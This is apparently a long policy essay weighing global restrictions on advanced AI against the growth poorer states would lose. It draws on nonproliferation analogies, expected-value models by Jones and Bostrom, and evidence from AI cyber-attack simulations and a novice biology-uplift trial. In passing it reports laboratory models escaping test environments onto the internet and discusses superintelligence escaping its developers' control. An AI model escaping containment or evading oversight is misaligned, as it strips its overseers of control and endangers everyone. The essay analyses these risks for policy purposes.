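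People who make this argument think advanced AI should be restricted because it could help people make biological weapons and attack infrastructure. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had little expertise, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. With step-by-step guidance from an AI, a similar group might produce an engineered virus instead. A virus copies itself, while a cure takes a long time to develop, and many viruses still have none. Operators of power grids and waterworks may leave software unpatched for years or even decades, so an AI that finds flaws helps attackers more than it helps the operators.

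Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and the buyer, and cameras in data centres would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could switch itself off if it detected that it had crossed a forbidden border. Developers would guard their models' weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, though not the best foreign intelligence services. States would agree never to release the weights of a model that matched expert virologists. Companies would check their customers' identities so that they could give virologists help that they refused to anonymous users.

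These controls target "rogue actors", which Hendrycks and colleagues define as terrorist groups and small pariah states. That makes their proposal much narrower than the NPT. They describe the treaty as a way of keeping bomb material from terrorists, but its main duties fall on states like Brazil and Egypt. A better precedent, which they also cite, is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The programme took nothing from Brazil, which therefore had no reason to complain about it.

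For the same reason, this is the easiest kind of AI restriction to justify. Most states would keep nearly all of the technology and accept some paperwork. Restricting the remaining states is harder to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues want models that could serve as weapons to stay with "responsible states", so somebody has to decide which states are responsible. The people of a pariah state would lose AI because of their government, which they may not have chosen.

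### A ban for everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a much wider ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, whoever built it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes their remedy as an indefinite global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. They seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest genetically engineering a team of geniuses to help manage its arrival.

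Hendrycks and colleagues worry mostly about who has AI, at least in their chapter on nonproliferation, so it makes sense for them to let some states keep what others may not have. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is deadly no matter who has it, so exempting the United States would defeat their purpose. India therefore could not call their ban a form of apartheid, but it could still object that the ban would stop everyone from using more advanced AI to discover medicines that Indians might later buy.

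Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the economic losses from restricting AI hardly matter, because no one would be alive to benefit from the growth. Their case therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe is. Others think a much lower probability would be enough to justify restrictions. Bostrom reports that they ask whether it would not be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation.

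### Excluded states are in danger too

Most of the people a nuclear bomb kills are near the explosion. An engineered virus could spread from one country to all the others within months, and a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California would be as dangerous to Kenyans as to Californians. Hendrycks and colleagues say that if one state loses control of its AI, it jeopardizes the security of every state.

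This gives excluded states a reason of their own to accept limits on AI. Kenya would be giving something up, but the limits would make Kenyans safer as well as Americans. Argentina benefits in a similar way when Brazil has no bomb, but limits on AI would benefit everyone, including states with no enemies.

However, Kenyans are protected mostly by restrictions on other people. Nobody in Kenya is about to train a frontier model, so stopping Kenyans from using one does almost nothing to prevent a laboratory elsewhere from losing control of its model. It might stop a Kenyan terrorist from misusing a model, but so might the safeguards and identity checks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, which would burden other Kenyans much less. The risk of a catastrophe that would kill Kenyans justifies restricting Kenya only to the extent that doing so makes the catastrophe less likely.

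### Three forms of the argument

People who argue that the risk of catastrophe outweighs the loss may be relying on expected value, precaution or a right. These grounds lead to different conclusions about who may be restricted and how far.

In terms of expected value, a restriction is worth having if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected benefit it destroys. Judging this requires knowing how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the restriction lowers its probability, and how to compare lost lives with lost income. If excluding Kenya lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9.99 per cent, the lost benefit has to be weighed against that reduction of 0.01 percentage points, not the full 10 per cent.

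**Precaution under deep uncertainty.** Many people doubt that anyone can credibly estimate the probability of catastrophe. Without such an estimate, a government might compare the worst that could happen under each policy and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls, who used a rule of this kind in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only in unusual circumstances, when people have no good basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the alternatives.

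Norwegians could plausibly say all of this about AI, because they would live well without it. Malawians could not say that they care little about further gains, because the life their country can guarantee them without those gains is short and poor. This argument for precaution is therefore much more persuasive in rich countries.

The argument also needs a way to rule out fanciful dangers, since one can imagine a disaster coming from almost any research. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly gets destroyed unless states greatly strengthen policing and global governance. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, meaning a technology that destroys civilisation. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* treats the hypothesis as an open question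 but adds that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That is a good reason to watch for such technologies, but it does not show that AI is one. If the mere possibility of disaster were enough to justify restrictions, the same reasoning would stop work on most new technologies.

A government could instead set a maximum acceptable risk. Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. As Hendrycks and colleagues tell the story, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of that would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. Calculations put the risk below this, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues would like the limit for AI to stay near Compton's, and fear that states in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. But Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from known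 physics, and no AI developer can do a similar calculation. Nobody could show that a frontier model met the limit, so in practice it would probably amount to a ban.

On one view, people have a right not to be endangered, so AI developers may not impose a risk of mass death on people who have not agreed to it, whatever the expected benefits. Similarly, a factory owner who stores explosives beside a school wrongs the children even if the explosives never go off, and he cannot defend himself by saying that the factory is very profitable, or even that the town is better off on balance.

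A threshold is necessary here too, because otherwise the argument would rule out driving, which imposes a very small risk on pedestrians without their consent. People tolerate traffic partly because nearly everyone gains from roads. An excluded state that shares the danger from AI but none of the gains has a much stronger complaint than a pedestrian does, but its complaint is against whoever creates the danger. Nigerians could object to a California laboratory building superintelligence, but the laboratory could not object on the same grounds to a Nigerian accountant using last year's model. The argument therefore strongly supports limits on building AI but only weakly supports limits on ordinary use.

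### How much risk economic growth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out what the expected-value approach implies for AI as a whole. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a model in which AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. It is worth going on with AI as long as

yearly risk × v < yearly growth

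where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, since Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss is worth 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should carry on. If the risk is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent and they should stop at once. (Jones says that he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.)

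How long they should carry on depends on how quickly extra money stops mattering to them, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much. As people get richer, v rises, because extra money matters less to them and they have a better life to lose.

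With logarithmic utility and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, people should use AI for 40 years. By then there is a one in three chance that they have gone extinct, and if they survive they are 55 times richer. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have faced a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

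Jones's other model has a single risk of extinction, when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting for each benefit.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | The same, with the death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
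| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk, because the benefit a person can get from wealth is limited. Jones points out that longer lives, unlike wealth, are measured in the same units as the danger, so people can rationally risk some years of life to gain more. On this reckoning, someone who expects AI to make the world rich should be fairly cautious, while someone who expects it to halve the death rate can accept a one-in-four chance of extinction and still come out ahead.

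### The break-even risk for an excluded state

Jones compares having AI with having none, but an excluded state more often has to choose between having AI now and having it some years late. An illustrative calculation, not a published estimate, shows how much safety the state should demand in return for the delay. It uses logarithmic utility, counts only people alive now, and assumes that the income loss lasts as long as they would otherwise live.

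Suppose AI adds g to yearly growth and a restriction keeps a state L years behind. As in the earlier calculation of what a lag costs, the state's income is then lower by a factor of exp(gL). With logarithmic utility, the loss of wellbeing in each year is simply gL, measured in years of consumption. A year of life is worth v in the same units. If the restriction removes a chance p that everyone dies, the state compares

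- life without the restriction, worth (1 − p)v for each year people would have lived
- life with it, worth v − gL for each of those years.

They are equal when p = gL/v. This is the break-even risk, the reduction in the chance of catastrophe at which a restriction is just worth its cost to the state. With v at 5 (slightly below Jones's American figure) and a lag of five years, the break-even risk is 0.5 per cent (0.025/5) if AI adds half a percentage point to growth, and 5 per cent (0.25/5) if it adds 5 points.

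| AI's addition to yearly growth | Lag | Break-even risk at v = 5 | Break-even risk at a tenth of the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Four months | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 points | Five years | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 5 points | Four months | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 5 points | Five years | 5% | 9% |
| 25 points | Five years | 25% | 46% |

If AI has a modest effect on growth, a restriction can be worthwhile even if it prevents little danger. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would bring twice the benefit needed to justify a five-year delay. If AI transforms the economy, the restriction would have to lower that chance by 5 or even 25 points to justify the same delay. People who expect a transformation usually expect more danger as well, so they cannot decide whether a restriction is worthwhile by considering only the economic gains or only the danger.

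These figures are for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is lower. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his argument, gives it as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. If the catastrophe killed 15 per cent of people, the break-even risk would be nearly seven times as high, and the 5 per cent in the table would become 33 per cent.

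When Jones gives more weight to future generations and assumes no gain in lifespan, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many would disagree, and would accept less risk of extinction than his table allows.

The calculation also shows why a state might accept a binding rule even though it would not hold back by itself. Suppose twenty states could each build a frontier model now, and each model would have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 9.5 per cent. Suppose also that waiting five years would make the models safe, but each state would consider its own delay as bad as a 0.5 per cent risk of killing everyone. A state that waits by itself lowers the total risk by about 0.45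 percentage points, slightly too little to justify the delay. If all twenty wait, each state bears the same loss from its delay, but the total risk falls by the full 9.5 points.

### Why poorer states may accept more risk

With logarithmic utility, reducing income to a tenth lowers v by the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. If a person's v is 5, someone with a tenth of their income has a v of about 2.7, so the break-even risks in the last column of the table are nearly double those at v = 5.

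The figure v measures how many years of her own consumption a person would give up for another year of life. A poor person's v is lower because she needs what she has for food, school fees and medicine, not because her life is worth less. A rich government would misuse the figure if it concluded that endangering poor people does less harm.

Jones expects people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, to be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards. Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a safer version. He adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

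So Senegal could reasonably reject a restriction that South Korea accepts. The two governments may agree about the danger and about what AI can do, but Senegal's may think its country would lose too much under the restriction.

Whether poor states should accept more risk depends on how much of the growth from AI they would get. Cerutti and colleagues estimated that AI would raise GDP in low-income countries by about half as much as in the United States. If Senegal gets 2.5 points of growth where a rich country gets 5, its break-even risk is 0.125/2.7, or 4.6 per cent, slightly below the rich country's 5 per cent. On those numbers, Senegal's greater need and its smaller gain almost cancel out. The case for accepting more risk is strongest for a country such as India, which is poor but has the skills and power stations to use AI well.

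(The logarithm should not be pushed too far. At a hundredth of the income it makes v about 0.4, which would mean that a year of life is worth less than five months of a very poor person's spending. Jones's steeper curves do worse, because with a coefficient of 2 a life at a tenth of average American consumption comes out as worse than death.)

Rich and poor states cannot each choose their own level of danger, because a catastrophe in one place would reach the other. Suppose a five-year lag for everyone removes a 7 per cent chance of extinction, and AI would add 5 points to growth everywhere. The rich country gains from the restriction, because it would accept the lag to remove any risk above 5 per cent. A country with a tenth of its income loses, because its threshold is 9 per cent. The poor country would need a payment of about 6 per cent of its income to offset its loss. The rich country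 could pay about 9.5 per cent of its own income and still gain, which per head is about fifteen times what the poor country needs.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention "negotiated benefit-sharing" at the end of their strategy, as part of a slow, internationally supervised path to superintelligence. On these figures, it should come much earlier. A rich country that asks a poor one to give up growth for everyone's safety can usually afford to compensate it, and the poor country has good reason to refuse if the rich one does not.

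### Very small chances of very large harms

A critic may object that if a large enough harm can justify any restriction, then a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction could justify shutting down the world's computers. Someone could defend any restriction this way, because it is always possible to imagine a large enough harm.

If only present people count, extinction is a very large but limited loss, so a tiny chance of it does not automatically justify a restriction. A restriction that gives up five years of modest growth has to lower the risk by half of one per cent to be worthwhile, and a one-in-a-billion chance is far too small for that. Most people who want to restrict AI do not rely on such small chances. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain, and others speak of a one-in-ten chance.

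The criticism is stronger against people who also count future generations in full. If extinction would prevent a million future lives for every person now alive, the break-even risk falls from 0.5 per cent to about five in a billion, and nobody can estimate a risk that small. But such tiny chances would matter just as much in the case against restricting AI. AI might prevent an asteroid strike or a natural pandemic, and the chance that it would is surely above five in a billion. Once both sides can appeal to vast numbers of future people, the size of the harm can't settle the dispute, which then depends on whether restricting AI makes extinction more or less likely overall.

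### Lives lost while people wait

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the strongest case that caution also leads to deaths. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, and so about 1,400 more years. On these assumptions, launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

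The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. A gain in average life expectancy also does not make it acceptable to take a 96 per cent chance that everyone dies in return for a 4 per cent chance that everyone lives for centuries.

When Bostrom allows people to wait while the technology gets safer, the answer changes. In his basic timing model, the right moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

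(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying now, m₁ is the chance after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 19 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that means waiting a little over nine years.

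Nineteen per cent is still a very high risk, and one of the model's simplifications makes it higher. A constant 1/40 chance of dying each year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it implies that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure is about 0.8 per cent, because most people's deaths are decades away. Waiting a few years therefore means fewer deaths than the model implies. With the real death rate, the same formula gives a launch threshold of about 6 per cent risk.

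Other models allow for some delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though Binder worried that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept higher risks. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* and, after later correcting an error in his code, found cases where the best policy includes a pause.

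The break-even calculation should still include lives lost through delay. If AI would halve a death rate of 1 per cent a year, as in Jones's more hopeful case, a five-year delay gives each person an extra 2.5 per cent chance of dying. The break-even risk then rises from 0.5 to about 3 per cent with modest growth, and from 5 to about 7.5 per cent with rapid growth. This overstates the loss, because most people who die are old and have fewer years to lose. For a state that cares about its people's lives, medicine could easily be a bigger reason than income to reject a restriction, especially a universal ban, which would slow the search for cures everywhere.

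The surgery comparison does not account for consent, and better numbers would not fix that. A surgeon operates only on patients who have agreed, but whoever launches superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk. A terminally ill woman may want to take that risk, but her wish does not entitle her to take it on behalf of her healthy neighbour's children. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent". He is 58, so Bostrom's reasoning implies that he should be less patient than most people, but he would rather not be killed by AI before he is 65.

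Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and in the version he posted online he says that other important factors would have to be considered. He advises moving quickly towards superintelligence and then being ready to slow down just before using it fully, when there is a real system to test.

### Disasters that restrictions could cause

A restriction might itself cause a disaster, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause on AI could do so. If the pause exempts national security, development may move from companies to armies, with less public oversight. Some states may continue development in secret, or go to war because they suspect others of doing so. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. People who no longer expect to get richer may fight harder over existing wealth. The apparatus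 that enforces the pause could also become the start of a totalitarian state.

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues that if a few people could destroy civilisation, governments would need to watch everyone closely enough to stop almost any small group in time. Hanson doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warns that relying too much on governance could cause harm.

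The possibility of such disasters raises the standard a restriction must meet. If the restriction has a chance q of causing an equally bad catastrophe, it must lower the original danger by more than gL/v + q. With modest growth, a five-year lag and a q of 1 per cent, the required reduction rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

The size of q depends on what the restriction covers. Tracking the chips in large data centres takes inspectors and cameras in a limited number of buildings. A ban on research into better algorithms would be far more intrusive, because researchers can develop ideas with little more than a laptop, so enforcing the ban would mean monitoring them individually. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that almost any government is better than extinction. That reply is good if extinction is nearly certain without the ban, but much weaker if the chance is 2 per cent.

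Unrestricted AI could also lead to tyranny. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could use it to build "an unshakable totalitarian regime". A government that followed Rawls's cautious rule would try to avoid the policy with the worst possible outcome, but both policies could have intolerable outcomes. It would then have to judge which outcome was more likely, even though it had adopted the rule because it thought nobody could estimate those likelihoods.

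## How strong the evidence of catastrophe is

Governments have much better evidence about the risk of catastrophe from nuclear weapons than from AI. On 6 August 1945 an American bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima, and three days later another destroyed much of Nagasaki. Together they killed well over a hundred thousand people, and nobody since has seriously doubted that a nuclear bomb can destroy a city.

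Physicists can also work out what larger bombs would do. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the energy released. A bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima therefore does the same blast damage about ten times as far away, over about a hundred times the area. Nobody has a formula like this for AI. A model whose score on a hacking test doubles might be able to harm twice as many people, a thousand times as many, or no more than before.

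According to a September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval published in Russian translation, AI has had no event like the atomic bombings, which turned fear into political action. Several laboratories have reported that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet, but these incidents did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the article, adds that an event like the bombings would make AI's risks undeniable. The *Foreign Affairs* article concludes that waiting for one would be too dangerous.

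A disaster can create the political will to act by frightening people, without proving much. If an AI-assisted attack blacked out Chicago, voters might demand a ban on frontier models, although the attack would show only that AI can help cause a city-wide blackout. People burdened by a ban are owed evidence of the danger it is meant to prevent, even if that evidence is undramatic.

### What Hiroshima left unproved

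Hiroshima showed what a nuclear bomb does to a city, but not how likely governments are to use one, or whether war becomes more likely as more governments have them, as premise 1 of the nuclear argument claims. Estimates of the effects of a full nuclear war are also forecasts. According to Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, calculated in 1960 that a war with the Soviet Union might kill 160 million Americans. He still expected most survivors to lead normal and happy lives, which appalled his reviewers.

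The *Foreign Affairs* article makes a similar point about the 81 years without a nuclear war. That record, which many people credit to treaties, hotlines and careful deterrence, depended partly on luck. In October 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly used a nuclear torpedo against American ships. The record is therefore weak evidence of how large the risk is. So the case for nonproliferation also relies on inference, though about a weapon whose effects have been observed.

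Before the first test in July 1945, scientists could only infer whether an atomic bomb would work and whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations suggested that it would work and would not ignite the atmosphere. According to Common Dreams, Compton later recalled thinking in 1942 that if the danger to the atmosphere proved real, "these bombs must never be made", even if that meant accepting Nazi rule. He wanted the danger calculated, but he was willing to accept that outcome without waiting for a demonstration.

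A catastrophe that people have only inferred can therefore justify action. But nobody has a theory for assessing AI's worst dangers the way scientists used physics to assess Arthur Compton's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

### How much proof a restriction needs

Courts already vary the standard of proof with the cost of being wrong. If wrongly convicting someone does harm C and wrongly acquitting someone does harm A, a court should convict when

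p > C/(C + A)

where p is the probability of guilt. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Read as C = 10A, that puts the threshold at 91 per cent. In a dispute over a debt, the two mistakes are about equally bad, and the threshold is 50 per cent.

The same formula applies to technology. If wrongly leaving a model unrestricted would be 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting it, a 1 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify restricting it, assuming the restriction would remove the danger. So the probability needed should fall as the possible harm grows. For example, demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt before acting against a possible pandemic would be a serious mistake.

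The evidence that a technology will cause a catastrophe is no stronger because the catastrophe would be large. Suppose, for illustration, that one new technology in a thousand would cause a catastrophe, and that experts warn about 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Only 1.8 per cent of their warnings would be right. If better tests cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, 15 per cent of the warnings would be right. A warning with a 1.8 per cent chance of being right might justify a short delay, but giving up several years of rapid growth would require one with a 15 per cent chance.

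There is also a moral reason to insist on good evidence. An American official who exaggerates the danger of a Brazilian model bears none of Brazil's loss if the model is restricted, and American companies may gain. Brazil can reasonably ask for tests that its own scientists can check, instead of accepting a risk estimate just because the person giving it is worried and well informed.

Yudkowsky and Soares would object that proof of an extinction risk would come too late, because nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone, as people learned from Hiroshima. This is a good objection to waiting for harm, and it makes it unfair to demand an AI disaster like Hiroshima as evidence. It is still fair to ask that a theory of how AI might kill everyone predict something earlier and smaller that researchers can look for. States could also agree in advance which findings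 would trigger a restriction, so that neither side could change the standard after seeing the results.

Some people would rather require developers to prove that their models are safe. Drug companies must prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, and that rule works because they can run trials. But a country that is barred from training a large model cannot run the tests that would show it is safe, so the requirement could easily become a permanent ban for that country.

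The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless rules and those that wait may leave people unprotected. The best response is probably to match the severity and length of a restriction to the strength of the evidence. A three-month delay for testing needs much less proof than a treaty that would keep Indonesia from training frontier models for decades. A restriction that expires unless someone justifies it again is also easier to defend than one that continues until the excluded states can disprove the danger.

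### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave the most developed argument against drastic restrictions on AI. They argued that AI will change the economy slowly, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new ability makes much difference. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted this but thought AI's risks were abnormal, because AI systems gain abilities that even their developers did not expect. He concluded that extraordinary government action could be justified.

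In their reply, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. They argue instead that some interventions need an especially strong justification. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it

- acts on harms that people expect, without evidence that they have happened;
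- restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- relies on emergency powers or executive orders in place of ordinary lawmaking.

A ban on Kenyans' use of frontier models would have the first two features in full. Kapoor and Narayanan say precaution needs a stronger justification, particularly where a less restrictive measure would also reduce the risk, but they do not rule it out.

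Their main alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms spread across the early internet, developers improved browsers and operating systems, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws, but governments did not take away people's computers. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them for free, and they have mostly helped defenders.

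Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer under an arms export law for releasing some. Encryption later made online banking possible. The example shows that officials can mistake a useful tool for a weapon, but not how often they do.

This is a strong case against treating the mere possibility of misuse as proof, but it is weaker in two places. First, resilience takes money and institutional competence, and the essay expresses doubt that even the American government has enough competence. A hospital in Malawi that cannot afford to replace its old computers will get little protection from advice to patch them. Second, the essay is about misuse, and better-defended hospitals would not stop a superintelligence that had escaped its developers' control.

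The sceptics' two claims also have opposite effects on the case for excluding a state. If the dangers of AI are smaller than people fear, a restriction prevents less harm. But if AI changes the economy slowly, the excluded state loses less, so less evidence is needed to justify the restriction.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

People often say that AI, unlike a bomb, is not a weapon. Whether this is true depends partly on what current models can do, and the evidence is clearest for hacking. It matters whether the evidence is of harm AI has done, an ability a model has shown in tests, or harm somebody forecasts.

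The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a system to find hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, completes them 73 per cent of the time.

Such tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires dozens of steps. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts without login details. The model has to find flaws, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

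A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The UK AI Security Institute says that no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. But an attacker does not need a high rate. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 per cent.

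In a real network, the earlier failures might alert somebody. AISI tested Mythos on small, undefended networks that it had already got inside, so the results show what it can do when nobody is trying to stop it. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and National Cyber Security Centre acknowledge in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of what happens in the real world.

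Later evidence comes closer to real conditions. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of them (38 per cent), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15 per cent). In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserved that level for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was judging its own product, and although the rating is more believable because it restricts what the company can sell, it is also flattering publicity.

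There is much less evidence of catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI than from nuclear weapons. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics reply that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is only slightly reassuring, because if a model brought a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 97 per cent chance of none in the first three months.

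The claim that AI is not a weapon is only partly true. A model that can break into a network and work through it without help is closer to a weapon than a textbook on hacking is. But unlike a bomb, the same model can also repair the network or do the company's accounts. Breaking into 20 undefended machines is also far less than an attacker would need to do to kill millions. That would probably require cutting off power or water over a large area for a long time, and none of these tests measures whether a model could do that.

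### Help for novices in a laboratory

Nobody doubts that biological weapons could do enormous harm, but it is uncertain how much AI helps someone who wants to start a pandemic. Current Affairs puts the deaths from COVID-19 at seven million and quotes Dario Amodei's fear that AI could end up "essentially making everyone a PhD virologist".

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants tried to learn five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The rest could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with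 the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. People in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

AI may still have helped. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. They also pooled the tasks in an analysis added afterwards, and estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

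Few people in either group finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices ten times as capable, but much weaker evidence about a doubling.

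The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A terrorist would have to find the materials and join the steps, so success in the trial would not have shown that a terrorist could succeed.

The risk also extends beyond novices. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true, because a model could speed up an expert team's work on a known weapon without helping the team invent a new one. But outsiders must rely largely on Anthropic's own assessment, and no published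 trial on the scale of Hong's has tested an expert team.

### How far experts disagree

In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Expert views have not converged since. Garton Ash's *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of killer robots murdering everyone, while also predicting an age of abundance. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, as saying "My intuition is, we're toast". Kapoor and Narayanan, who follow the same technology closely, think better defences can mostly handle the risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI.

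More testing of present models may not settle whether much more capable ones would turn on their makers. People who agree about what Mythos did in AISI's networks can still disagree about what a much more capable successor would do, because no test of Mythos covers that. Hinton also acknowledges that his view is an intuition.

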